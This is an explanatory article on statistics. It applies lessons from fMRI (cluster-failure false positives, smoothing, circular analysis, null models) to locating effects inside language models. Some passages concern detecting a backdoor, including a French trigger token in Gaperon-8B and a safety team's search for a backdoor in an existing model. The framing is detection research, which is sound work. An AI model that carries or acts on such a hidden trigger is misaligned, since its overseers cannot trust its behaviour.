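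The 2018 results also contradict the claim that only low thresholds produce too many false positives. In the single-group tests on the Beijing scans, permutation performed fairly well at p < 0.001, while every parametric method still produced too many. Eklund and colleagues maintain that the long-tailed correlation and the uneven smoothness best explain this. Other researchers had found the same long tail when they scanned inert test objects, so some of it comes from the scanner rather than the brain.

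A stricter final significance level does not solve the problem either. With a valid test, moving from 5% to 1% should cut false positives to a fifth, but in 18,000 parametric analyses it cut them only to 69% of their earlier number. A cluster with a reported p-value of 0.01 was therefore much weaker evidence than it appeared.

Both sides had overlooked another cause, the size of the voxels after resampling. Researchers resample every brain onto a common grid before comparing people, and they can choose how fine the grid is. Eklund and colleagues had used 2-millimetre voxels, the default in SPM and FSL, while Flandin and Friston had used 3-millimetre voxels. Mueller, Lepsien and colleagues (2017), in *Cluster failure*, a commentary on the original study, took 47 resting scans recorded at 3 × 3 × 4 millimetres and resampled them to grids as fine as 1 millimetre. As the voxels became smaller,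 the corrected p-values fell systematically in all 47 scans, on average to less than half their original value.

Resampling adds no information, so it should not make a result more significant. The software also estimated the noise as less smooth on finer grids, which leads the formula to predict smaller chance clusters and makes the observed cluster look more unusual. Flandin and Friston had combined a strict threshold with larger voxels, so their reanalysis can't show how much each contributed to the acceptable error rates. Mueller, Lepsien and colleagues warn that researchers could refine the grid until their result became significant.

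The evidence thus supports using p < 0.001, which greatly improves on p < 0.01 but does not fully solve the problem. Permutation avoids assumptions about the shape of the correlation and has controlled false positives better. *Controlling the familywise error rate in widefield optical neuroimaging of functional connectivity* found that a different assumption, that values are normally distributed, failed in mouse data. Random field theory based on that assumption gave an error rate of 15% for clusters and 62% for single pixels. A version for t-distributed values could bring both down to 5%.

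### What researchers did afterwards

*An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies* (Yeung, 2018) examined 388 task studies published in 2017, the year after *Cluster failure* was published. Of these, 270 (69.6%) used clusterwise inference for their main results, 92 tested voxels separately and 17 reported uncorrected statistics. Fewer than half of the 270 formed their clusters at p < 0.001 or a stricter threshold, while 121 used a more lenient threshold and 21 did not report one.

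Software defaults seem to have influenced the choice of threshold more than the debate did. About 71% of studies that used SPM, whose default is p < 0.001, met that standard, compared with only 23% of those that used FSL, whose default was 0.01. Just six of the 270 studies used permutation to obtain their cluster p-values. Many of the papers must have been under way before the debate began, so the survey provides little evidence about the debate's long-term influence.

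### What a significant cluster means

Even when a cluster test is valid, a significant result shows only that at least one voxel in the cluster responds, because the null hypothesis is that none do. Woo, Krishnan and Wager (2014), in *Cluster-extent based thresholding in fMRI analyses*, conclude that researchers can infer a signal somewhere within the cluster but cannot infer the significance of any particular location inside it. If a cluster of 2,000 voxels spans several anatomical regions, the test does not show that any particular one of them is active.

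In group studies, two different situations can produce the same significant cluster (Hupé, 2015, *Statistical inferences under the Null hypothesis*). Everyone in the group may respond weakly across the whole area, or each person may respond strongly in a different small part of it. Yet most of the papers Hupé reviewed, including some of his own, gave the coordinates of a single voxel as the location.

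More data can make an effect harder to locate, because as a study becomes more powerful, more voxels pass the cluster-forming threshold and separate clusters merge. The evidence for an effect gets stronger, but the area in which it might lie also grows. Woo and colleagues therefore recommend p < 0.001 as the most lenient default, and stricter thresholds or voxelwise tests for highly powered studies. They also ask researchers to make the spatial precision of their results clear to readers.

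### Scoring voxels by their surroundings

Threshold-free cluster enhancement, which Smith and Nichols introduced in 2009, removes the need to choose a cluster-forming threshold. It gives each voxel a score that combines its own height with the size of the clusters around it. The software raises a threshold h from zero to the voxel's own value t, and at each step it measures e(h), the size of the cluster that contains the voxel. The score is

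TFCE = ∫ e(h)^0.5 · h² dh, from h = 0 to h = t

An isolated voxel with a t of 3 scores 9. A voxel with the same t that belongs to a cluster of 100 voxels at every height scores 90. An isolated voxel would need a t of about 6.5 to match that. A permutation test on the maximum score then sets the significance threshold, so the method needs no formula for cluster size.

The exponents 0.5 and 2 are still choices, though researchers normally use these standard values. The result is also easy to misread. The published map marks individual voxels, but each voxel's score depends on its neighbours, so a voxel with no response of its own may be marked because it lies beside a strong one. In Yeung's survey, only nine of the 388 studies used the method.

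### Counting the active voxels in a cluster

All-resolutions inference addresses the limit on location by calculating a lower bound on the number of active voxels in a cluster (Rosenblatt, Finos and colleagues, 2018, *All-Resolutions Inference for Brain Imaging*). With 95% confidence, the bounds hold at once for every possible set of voxels in the brain. Researchers can therefore look at the results, pick an interesting part of a cluster and calculate a new bound for it from the same data. With ordinary tests, choosing a region after seeing the results would raise the error rate.

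The method uses the Simes test to check whether a set contains any active voxel. The test sorts the n p-values in the set, multiplies the i-th smallest by n/i and takes the smallest product as the p-value of the set. To correct for the enormous number of possible sets, the method rejects a set only if the test rejects that set and every larger set containing it. The bound is the size of the cluster minus the size of its largest subset that the method fails to reject.

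In a "brain" of four voxels with p-values of 0.03, 0.03, 0.03 and 0.6, the full set has a Simes p-value of 0.04, and every set of three also falls below 0.05. But any pair that includes the 0.6 voxel has a p-value of 0.06, so the method can't reject it. The largest set it fails to reject has two voxels, so at least two of the four must be active. It can't identify which two, because every voxel belongs to a pair it can't reject. Among the three voxels with p-values of 0.03, at least two are active, so narrowing the search to these three raises the guaranteed share of active voxels from 50% to 67%.

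Rosenblatt and colleagues applied the method to data from 34 people who pressed a button for some faces and held back for others. A standard analysis found a cluster of 1,845 voxels in the right frontal pole, and the method guaranteed that at least 46.2% of them were active. The guaranteed minimum was 28.5% for a cluster of 2,191 voxels in the right temporal lobe and nearby areas, and 5.9% for a cluster of 421 voxels around the left insula.

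Four other clusters had a guaranteed share of 0%, although all four were significant under random field theory. One of these, in the right superior frontal gyrus, contained 698 voxels and had a p-value below 0.001. A bound of zero means that the method can't guarantee even one active voxel in the cluster. The cluster may still be active, because the method is conservative and may miss weak effects. The calculation doesn't use random field theory, but the Simes test requires the same condition on correlation as the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. Earlier researchers had argued that brain maps meet this condition.

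### What larger units gain

A search for small effects across the brain may still need units larger than a cluster. Noble, Mejia and colleagues measured how often different tests detect known effects (*Improving power in functional magnetic resonance imaging by moving beyond cluster-level inference*, 2022). They repeatedly drew small samples from about 1,000 people who had performed seven tasks, and compared the results with those for the full group. Their units were connections between brain regions, so a "cluster" was a group of linked connections.

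Only tests of whole networks or of the whole brain reached 80% power, the usual target, for an effect of average size. They had over 20% more power on average than tests of single connections or clusters. Controlling the false discovery rate instead of the family-wise error rate also raised power considerably. The researchers judged the loss of specificity modest compared with these gains. But a positive result for a whole network does not show which of its connections changed, so the extra power is most useful to someone who can act on the whole network.

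### Groups of units in a neural network

Renumbering the neurons in an MLP layer, along with the matching weights, doesn't change what the network computes, so consecutive numbering doesn't make neurons a meaningful cluster. Researchers have to group them another way, for example by correlated activity or by the connections between them. *Topological cluster statistic (TCS)* (2024) is a precedent from brain imaging that uses the brain's physical wiring, as well as position, to guide how clusters are formed.

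Layers have an order, so a run of consecutive layers can serve as a cluster. Suppose a team compares harmful and harmless prompts in the residual stream after each of 32 layers and finds a significant difference in 12 layers in a row. Each layer adds to the stream, so a difference that arises by chance at one layer can persist through many later ones. A formula based on the assumption that correlations between layers fade quickly would give this run a p-value that is far too small. Random field theory led to the same error in brain imaging because it underestimated the correlation between distant voxels.

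The team can avoid the formula by shuffling the labels of whole prompts and recording the longest significant run each time. If 100 of 1,000 shuffles produce a run of 12 or more layers, the p-value is 0.1. Even if the run were significant, it would show only that the two sets of prompts differ in at least one of those layers. Someone editing the model would want to know the layer where the difference begins, and the test does not identify it.

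All-resolutions inference could narrow such a result, since it needs only one valid p-value per unit. For the 14,336 neurons in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, it might guarantee that at least 300 respond differently to harmful prompts, and the team could then calculate the bound for any smaller group. Researchers would first have to check that the neurons meet the method's condition on correlation, because an argument made for brain maps may not apply to them. The bound would also support only a predictive claim.

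Causal tests on groups have a similar limit. If ablating 100 neurons together changes a behaviour, the effect may come from one neuron, from all of them, or from a combination in which no single neuron has an effect alone. Ablating the group can reveal an effect that single ablations miss, particularly when other neurons compensate for the loss of one. Researchers still have to test smaller subsets of the group to find out which neurons are responsible.

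## Smoothing and pooling: what averaging over units gains and loses

Most fMRI researchers smooth their images before testing for effects, replacing the signal at each voxel with a weighted average of the signals around it. Averaging reduces noise, so it can reveal an effect too weak to detect in one voxel, but it also spreads every effect over a wider area. The same tradeoff applies when researchers average over neurons, token positions or layers.

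### How Gaussian smoothing works

The weights usually follow a bell-shaped curve, called the kernel. *Scalable and Adaptive Spatiotemporal Modeling for Task-Based fMRI Analysis* gives the weight of a voxel at distance d from the centre as

K(d) = exp(−d² / 2h²)

where h sets the width. The software usually rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. Researchers describe a kernel by its full width at half maximum, the distance between the two points where the weight is half that at the centre. This is about 2.35 times h.

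With 3-millimetre voxels and a 6-millimetre kernel, each directly adjacent voxel counts half as much as the central one. Stelzer and colleagues calculate that more than 90% of a voxel's smoothed signal comes from its neighbours, because it has so many in three dimensions. Soares and colleagues give 5 to 10 millimetres as the usual range for group studies. They recommend starting at twice the voxel size and using the least smoothing that achieves the purpose.

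### Choosing the width

The matched-filter theorem states that a signal is easiest to detect with a filter of the same shape and size. MRC CBU, a brain research unit in Cambridge, gives the example of a bell-shaped signal 10 millimetres wide, which a 10-millimetre kernel detects best. A wider kernel averages away more noise, but it also takes in more voxels that don't respond. For a bell-shaped effect of width s, a kernel of width r and noise that is independent between voxels, the signal-to-noise ratio at the peak is proportional to

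(r / (s² + r²))^(3/2)

The signal-to-noise ratio is largest when the kernel is as wide as the effect (r = s). A kernel half or twice the ideal width still gives 72% of the best ratio, but one four times the ideal width gives only 32%. Researchers rarely know an effect's width in advance, and one brain can contain effects of several widths, so any fixed kernel will smooth the narrow ones too much and the diffuse ones too little.

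Smoothing also compensates for differences between people, whose active areas do not line up exactly even after software fits their brains to a common shape. Mikl, Mareček and colleagues (2008), in *Effects of spatial smoothing on fMRI group inferences*, include this scatter in the matched-filter formula. For an effect of width s and scatter of width a, the best kernel has width √(s² + a²), so for a 6-millimetre effect with 7 millimetres of scatter, the best kernel is about 9 millimetres wide. Smoothing recovers only part of the loss. In simulations they cite, scatter as wide as the effect lowered the signal-to-noise ratio by 41%, equivalent to losing 65% of the participants.

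Random field theory gives another reason to smooth. Flandin and Friston explain that its formulas for a continuous surface suit a grid of voxels only if the smoothness of the data exceeds the voxel size. The usual minimum is twice the voxel size. Smoother data also receive a milder correction for multiple comparisons, as NISOX's *FWHM & RESEL details for SPM and FSL* (2013) explains. The theory counts "resels", blocks whose sides equal the smoothness of the data, instead of voxels. If 50,000 voxels of 3 millimetres have a smoothness of 9 millimetres, each resel contains 27 voxels and the brain contains about 1,850 resels. Mikl and colleagues found that this milder correction contributed less to detection than smoothing's effect on the signal and noise.

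### What the width changes in practice

Mikl and colleagues scanned 20 volunteers who counted rare strings of Xs among frequent strings of Os, and analysed the scans with smoothing kernels from 2 to 30 millimetres wide. In three of the five brain regions, the t statistic was highest at 8 to 10 millimetres. In the thalamus, a small structure, it first peaked at 6 millimetres. The average response shrank steadily as the kernel widened, but the variation between people shrank faster up to about 8 millimetres, so t rose before it fell.

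The peaks also moved. With kernels up to 14 millimetres, most stayed within about 5 millimetres of their original position, but one moved by up to 10 millimetres. With a 26-millimetre kernel, two pairs of neighbouring peaks merged.

Smoothing can make a map more reliable but less accurate. Ellis and Aizenberg (2026), in *Anatomically constrained volumetric smoothing enhances fMRI reliability while avoiding smoothing artifacts*, found that wider kernels made two scans of the same person agree better in a touch experiment. In data from ten people who each completed 20 runs of a movement task, they then compared maps based on two runs with the average of all 20. Kernels of 6 millimetres or more reduced the overlap with that average. Averaging unsmoothed scans may favour narrow kernels, but individual maps also showed activation spreading into white matter and across a fold into the neighbouring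 ridge of the brain.

Ellis and Aizenberg also analysed 549 resting scans as if the participants had been performing a task. The share of voxels with a false response tended to rise with kernel width, though it stayed below 5% on average when they also applied a cluster threshold. This share differs from the family-wise error rate, which counts a scan as one error even if only 1% of its voxels are false positives.

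Smoothing can spread a real effect into neighbouring voxels, and corrections for multiple comparisons can't remove this false activation because the smoothed signal there follows the task. In *Optimising neonatal fMRI data analysis*, a study of infants' responses to painful stimulation, more smoothing raised the number of significant voxels in a voxelwise test from about 14,000 to 140,000, and the share wrongly placed in white matter from 13% to 21%. However, the map without smoothing missed several regions that the researchers considered important, including the cerebellum and part of the thalamus, so some of the extra area in a smoothed map may be real. *Topography of hippocampal connectivity with sensorimotor cortex* makes this argument about the areas it detected with a 10-millimetre kernel, which were much larger than those it detected with a 6-millimetre kernel.

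Smoothing can also shift the measured location in the same direction in every study. Sacchet and Knutson (2013), in *Spatial smoothing systematically biases the localization of reward-related brain activity*, examined 23 studies of the nucleus accumbens, a small structure that responds when people expect a reward. Studies with smoothing kernels under 6 millimetres placed the peak of activity about 4 millimetres further forward than studies with kernels over 7 millimetres. They then reanalysed one dataset of 22 people with kernels from 0 to 12 millimetres, and the peak moved backwards as the kernel widened. White matter, which gives little signal, surrounds the front of the structure, while grey matter surrounds the back, so averaging pulls the peak backwards. Studies that use the same wide kernel can therefore agree on a location that is too far back.

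Averaging also erases any pattern finer than the kernel. *Vascular contributions to pattern analysis* tested how well a classifier could identify tones from activity in the auditory cortex. Smoothing with a 4-millimetre kernel did not significantly change accuracy, but a 6-millimetre kernel reduced it.

### The pooling formula

A simpler case, in which every unit has equal weight, shows when averaging helps. Suppose a pool contains w units, and k of them respond with the same expected z-score, z. (A z-score is an effect divided by its standard error, like t in a large sample.) The other units contribute only noise. The z-scores then have an expected sum of k·z. If the noise is independent, the variances add up to w, so the sum has a standard deviation of √w. Dividing one by the other gives

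pooled z = z · k / √w

The table applies this to a layer of 4,096 units in which 16 respond with z = 2. It assumes that all 16 fall into the same pool. The last column gives the z-score a pool needs to pass a Bonferroni correction for the number of pools.

| Units per pool | Number of pools | Expected z of the responsive pool | z needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,096 | 2 | 4.4 |
| 16 | 256 | 8 | 3.7 |
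| 256 | 16 | 2 | 3.0 |
| 4,096 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.0 |

The effect is easy to detect only in pools of 16. Pooling w units gives a higher expected z-score than a single responsive unit only if more than √w of them are responsive, so a pool of 4,096 needs more than 64 responsive units.

The benefit of pooling also depends on how many responsive units share a pool. If a boundary splits the 16 responsive units into two groups of eight, each pool of 16 has an expected z of 4 and passes only slightly more often than not. If each responsive unit falls into a different pool, each of those pools has an expected z of 0.5. Testing units individually would then work better than pooling, though with an expected z of 2 they would still rarely pass.

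### Correlated noise and opposite signs

Noise that the units share does not average out. If every pair of units has a noise correlation of ρ, the formula becomes

pooled z = z · k / √(w · (1 + (w − 1)·ρ))

With ρ = 0.1, the three pools in the example have expected z-scores of about 5.1, 0.4 and 0.02 instead of 8, 2 and 0.5. Even if every unit in the pool responded with z = 2, adding units could never raise the pooled z above 2/√0.1, or about 6.3. With independent noise, 256 such units would give a pooled z of 32.

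Noise is likely to be correlated across units in a neural network, because an unusual prompt can change many activations together. Researchers can account for this by averaging the units on each prompt, then calculating the standard error across prompts. Calculating a z-score for each unit, summing these scores and dividing by √w would overstate the evidence.

Averaging also cancels effects of opposite sign. If eight neurons are more active on harmful prompts and eight are less active by the same amount, their expected average difference is zero. Squaring the z-scores before adding them prevents this, but the total no longer shows the direction of the effect, and unresponsive units still dilute the effect.

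### Why neurons have no natural neighbours

Smoothing works on brain images because nearby voxels often respond alike. The numbering of neurons in an MLP doesn't show which ones respond alike, since renumbering them along with their weights leaves the function unchanged. This property, called permutation symmetry, holds because the MLP adds up its neurons' contributions and the order of addition doesn't matter. Smoothing by index could therefore give different maps for two networks that behave identically on every input.

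The sign of an activation can be arbitrary. In a gated MLP, reversing the signs of both the weights that produce a neuron's "up" value and its output vector does not change the function. Whether two effects cancel in an average may therefore depend on a choice of sign that does not affect the model's behaviour.

Convolutional networks are a partial exception. Researchers can reorder the channels in the same way, but positions within a channel correspond to positions in the image, so smoothing across those positions is meaningful.

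Smoothing can produce apparent clusters even when units are placed at random, so clusters in a smoothed map are not evidence that the network has regions. In *TopoLM*, Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues (2024) assigned the units of an ordinary language model to random positions on a grid and measured whether neighbouring units had similar preferences for verbs or nouns. They used Moran's I, which measures similarity between neighbours on a scale from −1 to 1. It was 0.11 for the original activations and 0.60 after Gaussian smoothing.

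### Token positions and adjacent layers

Tokens have a real order, so "near" can mean close together in the text. Averaging a neuron's activation over a prompt preserves which neuron responded but loses where in the prompt it responded. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues, 2026) averages over all tokens in each two-second window of a video to match the interval between brain scans.

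Averaging over positions suits a property that persists through a text, such as its language, much better than a brief signal. Suppose a neuron responds at only one of 400 positions, ten standard deviations above its usual level. With independent noise, the pooled z is 10/√400, or 0.5. Taking the maximum over positions preserves the response, but longer prompts have more chances to produce a high maximum, so the two sets of prompts need similar lengths. Researchers who know which position carries the signal can read that position alone. In the late layers of Gaperon-8B, for example, the signal of the French trigger is almost entirely at the last of its nine tokens, so averaging over all nine could cut its z-score to a third.

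Layers are "near" each other when they are consecutive in the computation. Averaging the same entry of the residual stream over several layers makes sense because each layer adds to the stream it receives. MLP neurons with the same index in two layers have no such connection, because each layer numbers its neurons in its own arbitrary order.

Averaging the stream over layers gains little, however, because most of its content carries over from one layer to the next. If the noise in four layers has a correlation of 0.9 and all four show the effect equally, pooling them raises z by only 4%, and researchers can no longer tell at which layer the effect begins. Pooling the layers' separate outputs would avoid some of this correlation, but it could mix different steps of one process, such as recognising a trigger and producing the response.

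### Grouping neurons that behave alike

Researchers can also define "near" by correlated activity, so that two neurons are close if their activations rise and fall together across many prompts. This definition depends on the choice of prompts rather than on how the neurons are numbered. Two neurons that respond similarly to ordinary text may respond differently to a rare trigger, and averaging them would hide the difference.

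Neurons treated as neighbours because they are correlated may also share noise, which can limit the benefit of averaging them. If 16 neurons each have z = 2 and their noise has a correlation of 0.5, the pooled z is 2.7, compared with 8 if the noise were independent. Some of the correlation used for grouping may come from a shared response to the prompts, in which case the remaining noise is less correlated and pooling helps more.

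Researchers can use the weights alone to define two neurons as near if their output vectors point in almost the same direction. Adding the neurons' activations, each weighted by the length of its output vector, then measures how far they together push the residual stream in that direction. If the vectors point in opposite directions, researchers can subtract one weighted activation from the other, which also removes the arbitrary sign in a gated MLP.

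This grouping loses information about why each neuron activated. One neuron might promote French because the prompt is in French and another because the prompt contains a trigger, and their sum would not distinguish the two causes. The weighted sum is also a direction in activation space, so a team that pools neurons this way has in effect changed its unit of analysis from neurons to directions.

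### Models trained with a spatial layout

Another approach is to use a topographic model, which gives units positions and is trained so that neighbours become similar. *TopoNets* (2025) arranges a layer's output units on a two-dimensional sheet, while *Topoformer* (2025) restricts units to local connections.

Rathi and colleagues placed 784 units from each attention or MLP output on a 28 × 28 grid. These are entries of the part's output, not the hidden neurons inside the MLP. During training, they added a penalty to the usual loss for predicting the next token:

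spatial loss = ½ · (1 − corr(r, d))

Here r lists the correlations between the activations of pairs of units, and d lists the inverse distances between them. The penalty is small when nearby units have similar activity and distant units do not. Each layer had its own random arrangement of units, because otherwise the model reduced the penalty by passing the same pattern from layer to layer.

The resulting model, TopoLM, had a Moran's I of 0.48 for verbs and nouns before any smoothing, compared with 0.11 for the same design without the penalty. It scored 5 points lower on a grammar benchmark and 3 points higher on a general language benchmark. Smoothness and selectivity need separate tests, because a map can be smooth without containing selective clusters. The researchers also tested a Topoformer model, whose maps were even smoother, at 0.66, but only about 11% of its units responded significantly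 differently to verbs and nouns, and the researchers found no selective clusters.

Training a network for a spatial layout does not ensure that the units behind a behaviour end up close together. In *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*, Ranka, Pandere and D'souza (2026) trained image transformers with and without a spatial penalty. For each image category, they chose the 16 most activated units and copied their activations into the network while it processed an image from another category. Without the penalty, this changed the output 1.68 times as much as copying the activations of 16 random units. With the strongest penalty, the ratio was 2.79, and accuracy fell by 1.6 percentage points.

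These 16 units were still widely scattered. Their average distance on the grid was 9.9, compared with 10.6 for random units, so a smoothing kernel would have mixed them with many others. The selectivity of single units did not change either. The reported p-value for the increase in the ratio (below 0.0001) overstates the certainty of the result, because the test treats 60 combinations of category and network as separate observations. There were only three trained networks per setting, and a test on their averages gave p = 0.08.

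The more basic limitation is that a layout belongs to the model trained with it. A team looking for a backdoor in an existing model can't assume that a topographic model stores it in a corresponding place. AlKhamissi and colleagues come closer to solving this by fine-tuning an existing model, Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, instead of training a new one. After each layer, they inserted a trained projection that maps the residual stream onto a sheet and back, so each position on the sheet is a direction in the stream. The sheets of consecutive layers lie side by side, so the spatial penalty also covers neighbouring layers.

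The fine-tuned model performed as well as the original on a test with images, sound and text. Suppressing the 10% of its vision units most selective for faces almost eliminated its ability to identify faces and left other categories largely intact. But the researchers note that selecting units by their responses allows similar interventions in models without a layout. Fine-tuning might also alter the behaviour a safety team is looking for, so the team would still have to check in the original model any location it found on the sheet.

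## Null models and independent data: how to tell a location from an artefact

Before trusting a location, researchers need to measure its effect on data they did not use to find it. They also need a null model, a comparison in which the effect they are looking for is absent, to see what results their method produces by chance.

### Choosing and measuring on the same data

Brain imaging researchers often select the voxels that respond most strongly to a task, then report how strongly those voxels respond. If both steps use the same scans, the analysis is circular. Noise raises some measurements and lowers others, and selection favours the raised ones, so the reported response is too large.

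Suppose a team compares 1,000 neurons on 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts, and every neuron has a true d of 0.2. Each estimate of d then has a standard error of about 0.1. If the errors are independent, the ten highest estimates average about 0.47, but the same ten neurons average about 0.2 on 400 new prompts. If no neuron had any effect, the ten highest estimates would still average 0.27 on the original prompts, and those neurons would average about zero on the new ones. This inflation grows with the number of neurons searched. The top 100 of the 458,752 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B would average about 0.38 from noise alone.

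Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, called this "double dipping" and showed that it can mislead badly. They used brain scans of people who judged whether pictured objects were animate or, in a second task, whether they were pleasant. They selected the voxels that differed between any two conditions in a region that helps to recognise objects, then trained a classifier on the odd runs and tested it on the even ones. The classifier identified both the type of object and the person's task with more than 90% accuracy, but it did equally well when they replaced the scans with random numbers.

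Splitting the data into odd and even runs did not prevent circularity, because the researchers had already used all the runs to select voxels. When they selected voxels without the test runs, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, accuracy for the task also fell to chance, while accuracy for the type of object fell to about 75% but remained significant. The circular analysis had therefore produced a spurious effect of task and exaggerated a real effect of object type.

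A correctly located region can also give a distorted measurement. Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a region that responded equally to conditions A and B but not to D. They located the region by comparing A with D, using a valid correction for multiple comparisons, and then compared A with B in the same data. The difference between A and B was significant at p < 0.05 in 20 of 100 simulations, because the selection had favoured voxels in which noise raised the response to A.

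Circular analysis was common in fMRI research. Of 134 fMRI papers that five leading journals published in 2008, 57 (42%) contained at least one, although the researchers who surveyed them did not think that all of these papers' main claims were wrong. *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition* (Vul, Harris and colleagues, 2009) examined reports that brain activity correlated with personality or emotion at 0.8 or more. Vul and colleagues estimated that, because both measurements are unreliable, even a perfect underlying relationship should produce a correlation of only about 0.74. They asked the researchers behind 55 articles how they had chosen their voxels. Of the 53 who replied, 28 had selected voxels for their correlation with the trait and then reported that correlation from the same data.

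Nichols and Poline (2009), in a commentary on the article, thought its argument was overstated and its main points were already familiar to the field. Yarkoni (2009), in *Big Correlations in Little Studies*, agreed that the correlations were inflated but mainly blamed small samples. With 20 people and a threshold of p < 0.005, a correlation must reach about 0.6 to be significant. If the true correlation is 0.4, a study detects it only 13% of the time, and the significant results average 0.69. The inflation occurs even if researchers choose the region in advance, because they still select which results to emphasise.

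Measuring the effect on separate data deals with both kinds of selection, provided that researchers report the second estimate whether or not it is significant. Vul and colleagues suggest using half of each person's scans to choose voxels and the other half to measure them. Brain imaging researchers have less data to spare, but researchers who study a language model can usually write more prompts. The new prompts should not just reword the old ones, since they could share the same accidental features. If a team tries twenty selection rules and keeps the one with the best test result, it needs a third set of prompts to measure the effect.

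### Seventy analyses of one dataset

Results also depend on how researchers analyse the data. *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams* (Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues, 2020) describes how 70 teams analysed the same brain scans of 108 people making risky decisions. Each team used its usual methods to test the same nine hypotheses about activity in particular brain regions, and no two teams used the same sequence of steps. The share of teams reporting a significant result was 84% for one hypothesis, 6% for three others, and between 21% and 37% for the remaining five. On average, 20% of teams disagreed with the majority, where the maximum possible is 50%.

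Before thresholding, most of the maps were fairly similar. In the largest group of teams, the average correlation between maps was 0.44 to 0.85, depending on the hypothesis. After thresholding, the maps overlapped little, with a median overlap of at most 0.06 among the voxels that any team marked as active. The teams' results still varied about as much when the researchers applied one threshold and one definition of each region to all the maps, so different thresholds were not the only cause.

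Smoothness had the strongest association with a positive result, but the width of the smoothing kernel alone did not predict one, so other processing steps probably contributed. For two hypotheses, seven teams produced maps that were roughly the reverse of the majority's, and at least four of those teams had failed to separate the response to potential gains from the general response to the task. Combining all the teams' maps revealed significant activity for eight of the nine hypotheses, so the scans contained a consistent signal.

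Searching for a circuit in a language model involves similar choices. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) looked for the circuit that GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model, uses to identify which person in a sentence receives something. Mahale varied seven choices, including the ablation method and the measure of success, and took every option from a published implementation. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. Mahale then used a fixed rule to summarise each circuit by its size and the layers that contributed most.

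Two randomly chosen combinations of settings gave different summaries 73% of the time. The most common summary (41%) described a large circuit mainly in the early layers, and the second most common (28%) described a small circuit mainly in the late layers. When all combinations used the same measure of success, two of them still disagreed 59% of the time. When two combinations found circuits of equal size, they disagreed about the main layers 27% of the time. These figures come from one small model and one task, so they may not apply elsewhere. But a team that reports a location from a single combination can't know whether another reasonable combination would have given a different one.

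### What an untrained network shows

A result can also hold on new data and under every reasonable analysis without reflecting anything the network has learned. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) describes an early example involving saliency maps, which are meant to highlight the parts of an image that matter most to a network's decision. Several methods produced almost the same maps after researchers replaced all the network's weights with random ones. Many of the maps also resembled the output of a simple edge detector.

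*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* extends this check to language models. In the untrained BERT model described earlier, some correlations with film-review sentiment were significant before correction. Probes trained on each layer's activations, averaged over each sentence's tokens, also achieved nontrivial accuracy.

The probes' results are harder to dismiss than the correlations, because the probes were accurate even on sentences left out of training. Random layers scramble the information about which words a sentence contains but don't destroy it, so a probe can still learn that words such as "terrible" tend to appear in negative reviews. A probe can therefore predict the sentiment of new sentences even if the network doesn't compute it.

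The researchers therefore compared trained networks with 100 randomized copies. For the third task in the table, the copies kept the trained word embeddings, which are the vectors that represent each token before the first layer.

| Property and model | Compared with a simple baseline | Compared with 100 randomized networks |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews, BERT | Every layer does much better | No layer is significantly better, though later layers come closer |
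| Parts of speech, BERT | Layers throughout the model look informative | Only the middle layers are significantly better |
| Latitude and longitude of places, Pythia-160M | Even the embeddings do much better | The final layers are clearly better |

In the geographical task, a probe on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. A probe still explained about 38% after the embeddings had passed through random layers. Using guessing as the baseline would have made the later layers look like the source of information that was already present before the first layer.

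A layer can fail this test and still contain the information. The researchers make this point about parts of speech, which a probe can largely read from the embeddings. The test measures what the trained layers add, and they can add little when a property is already easy to read from the words themselves.

### Which null model to use

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several null models besides fully random weights, and ablation studies commonly use random units as another. Each null model changes one aspect of the analysis and keeps the rest the same.

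| Null model | What stays the same | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights throughout | The architecture and the inputs | Did training produce this result? |
| One reinitialized block | The other trained blocks | Does the result depend on what this block learned? |
| Randomly rotated activations | Distances and angles between activations | Is the result tied to individual neurons? |
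| Shuffled labels | The trained network and its activations | Is the association stronger than chance would produce? |
| Random units, matched for layer and number | The trained network and the intervention | Do these units matter more than others? |

A rotation replaces each neuron with a mixture of all the neurons in its layer without losing any information. If the mixtures look as selective as the original neurons, there is little reason to treat single neurons as special. This null model is useless for testing an ordinary linear probe, which can learn to undo the rotation and perform equally well.

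A model with random weights is a weak null for a behaviour that only a trained model can show. It cannot refuse a request, so almost any finding about refusal will exceed this baseline. A copy of the model from before safety training would be a more demanding comparison.

A shuffled-label test can also be too easy to pass. *PhysSAE* (2026) studied networks trained to solve physics equations, in which quantities vary smoothly over space and time. Shuffling a quantity between positions destroys its smoothness, so every quantity passed the test. The paper instead compared each network with untrained networks and with networks trained on other equations, which also compute smooth functions.

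When researchers search for the best units, the null model has to include the same search. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) repeated its search for interpretable features on untrained versions of three language models. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the features scored 0.60 to 0.68 in the untrained models and 0.76 to 0.84 in the trained ones. In one untrained model, 11 of 175 concepts passed the study's threshold of 0.75.

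*What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (2026), which tested 141 hypotheses, calls the choice of null model one of its most consequential decisions. Its strictest test compares each result with the highest threshold set by any of its nulls. Rubinov (2023), in *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, recommends building existing knowledge into the null. For a supposed refusal neuron, this could mean checking whether a prompt's length and topic already predict the neuron's activation.

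### How many null draws are enough

Suppose researchers repeat an analysis on B random networks or random sets of units. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of null results at least as large as the real one) / (B + 1)

As with shuffled labels, the real result counts alongside the B random draws, so p cannot be below 1/(B + 1). The minimum is 0.048 with 20 draws and 0.0099 with 100, so 20 draws are just enough for one test at the 5% level.

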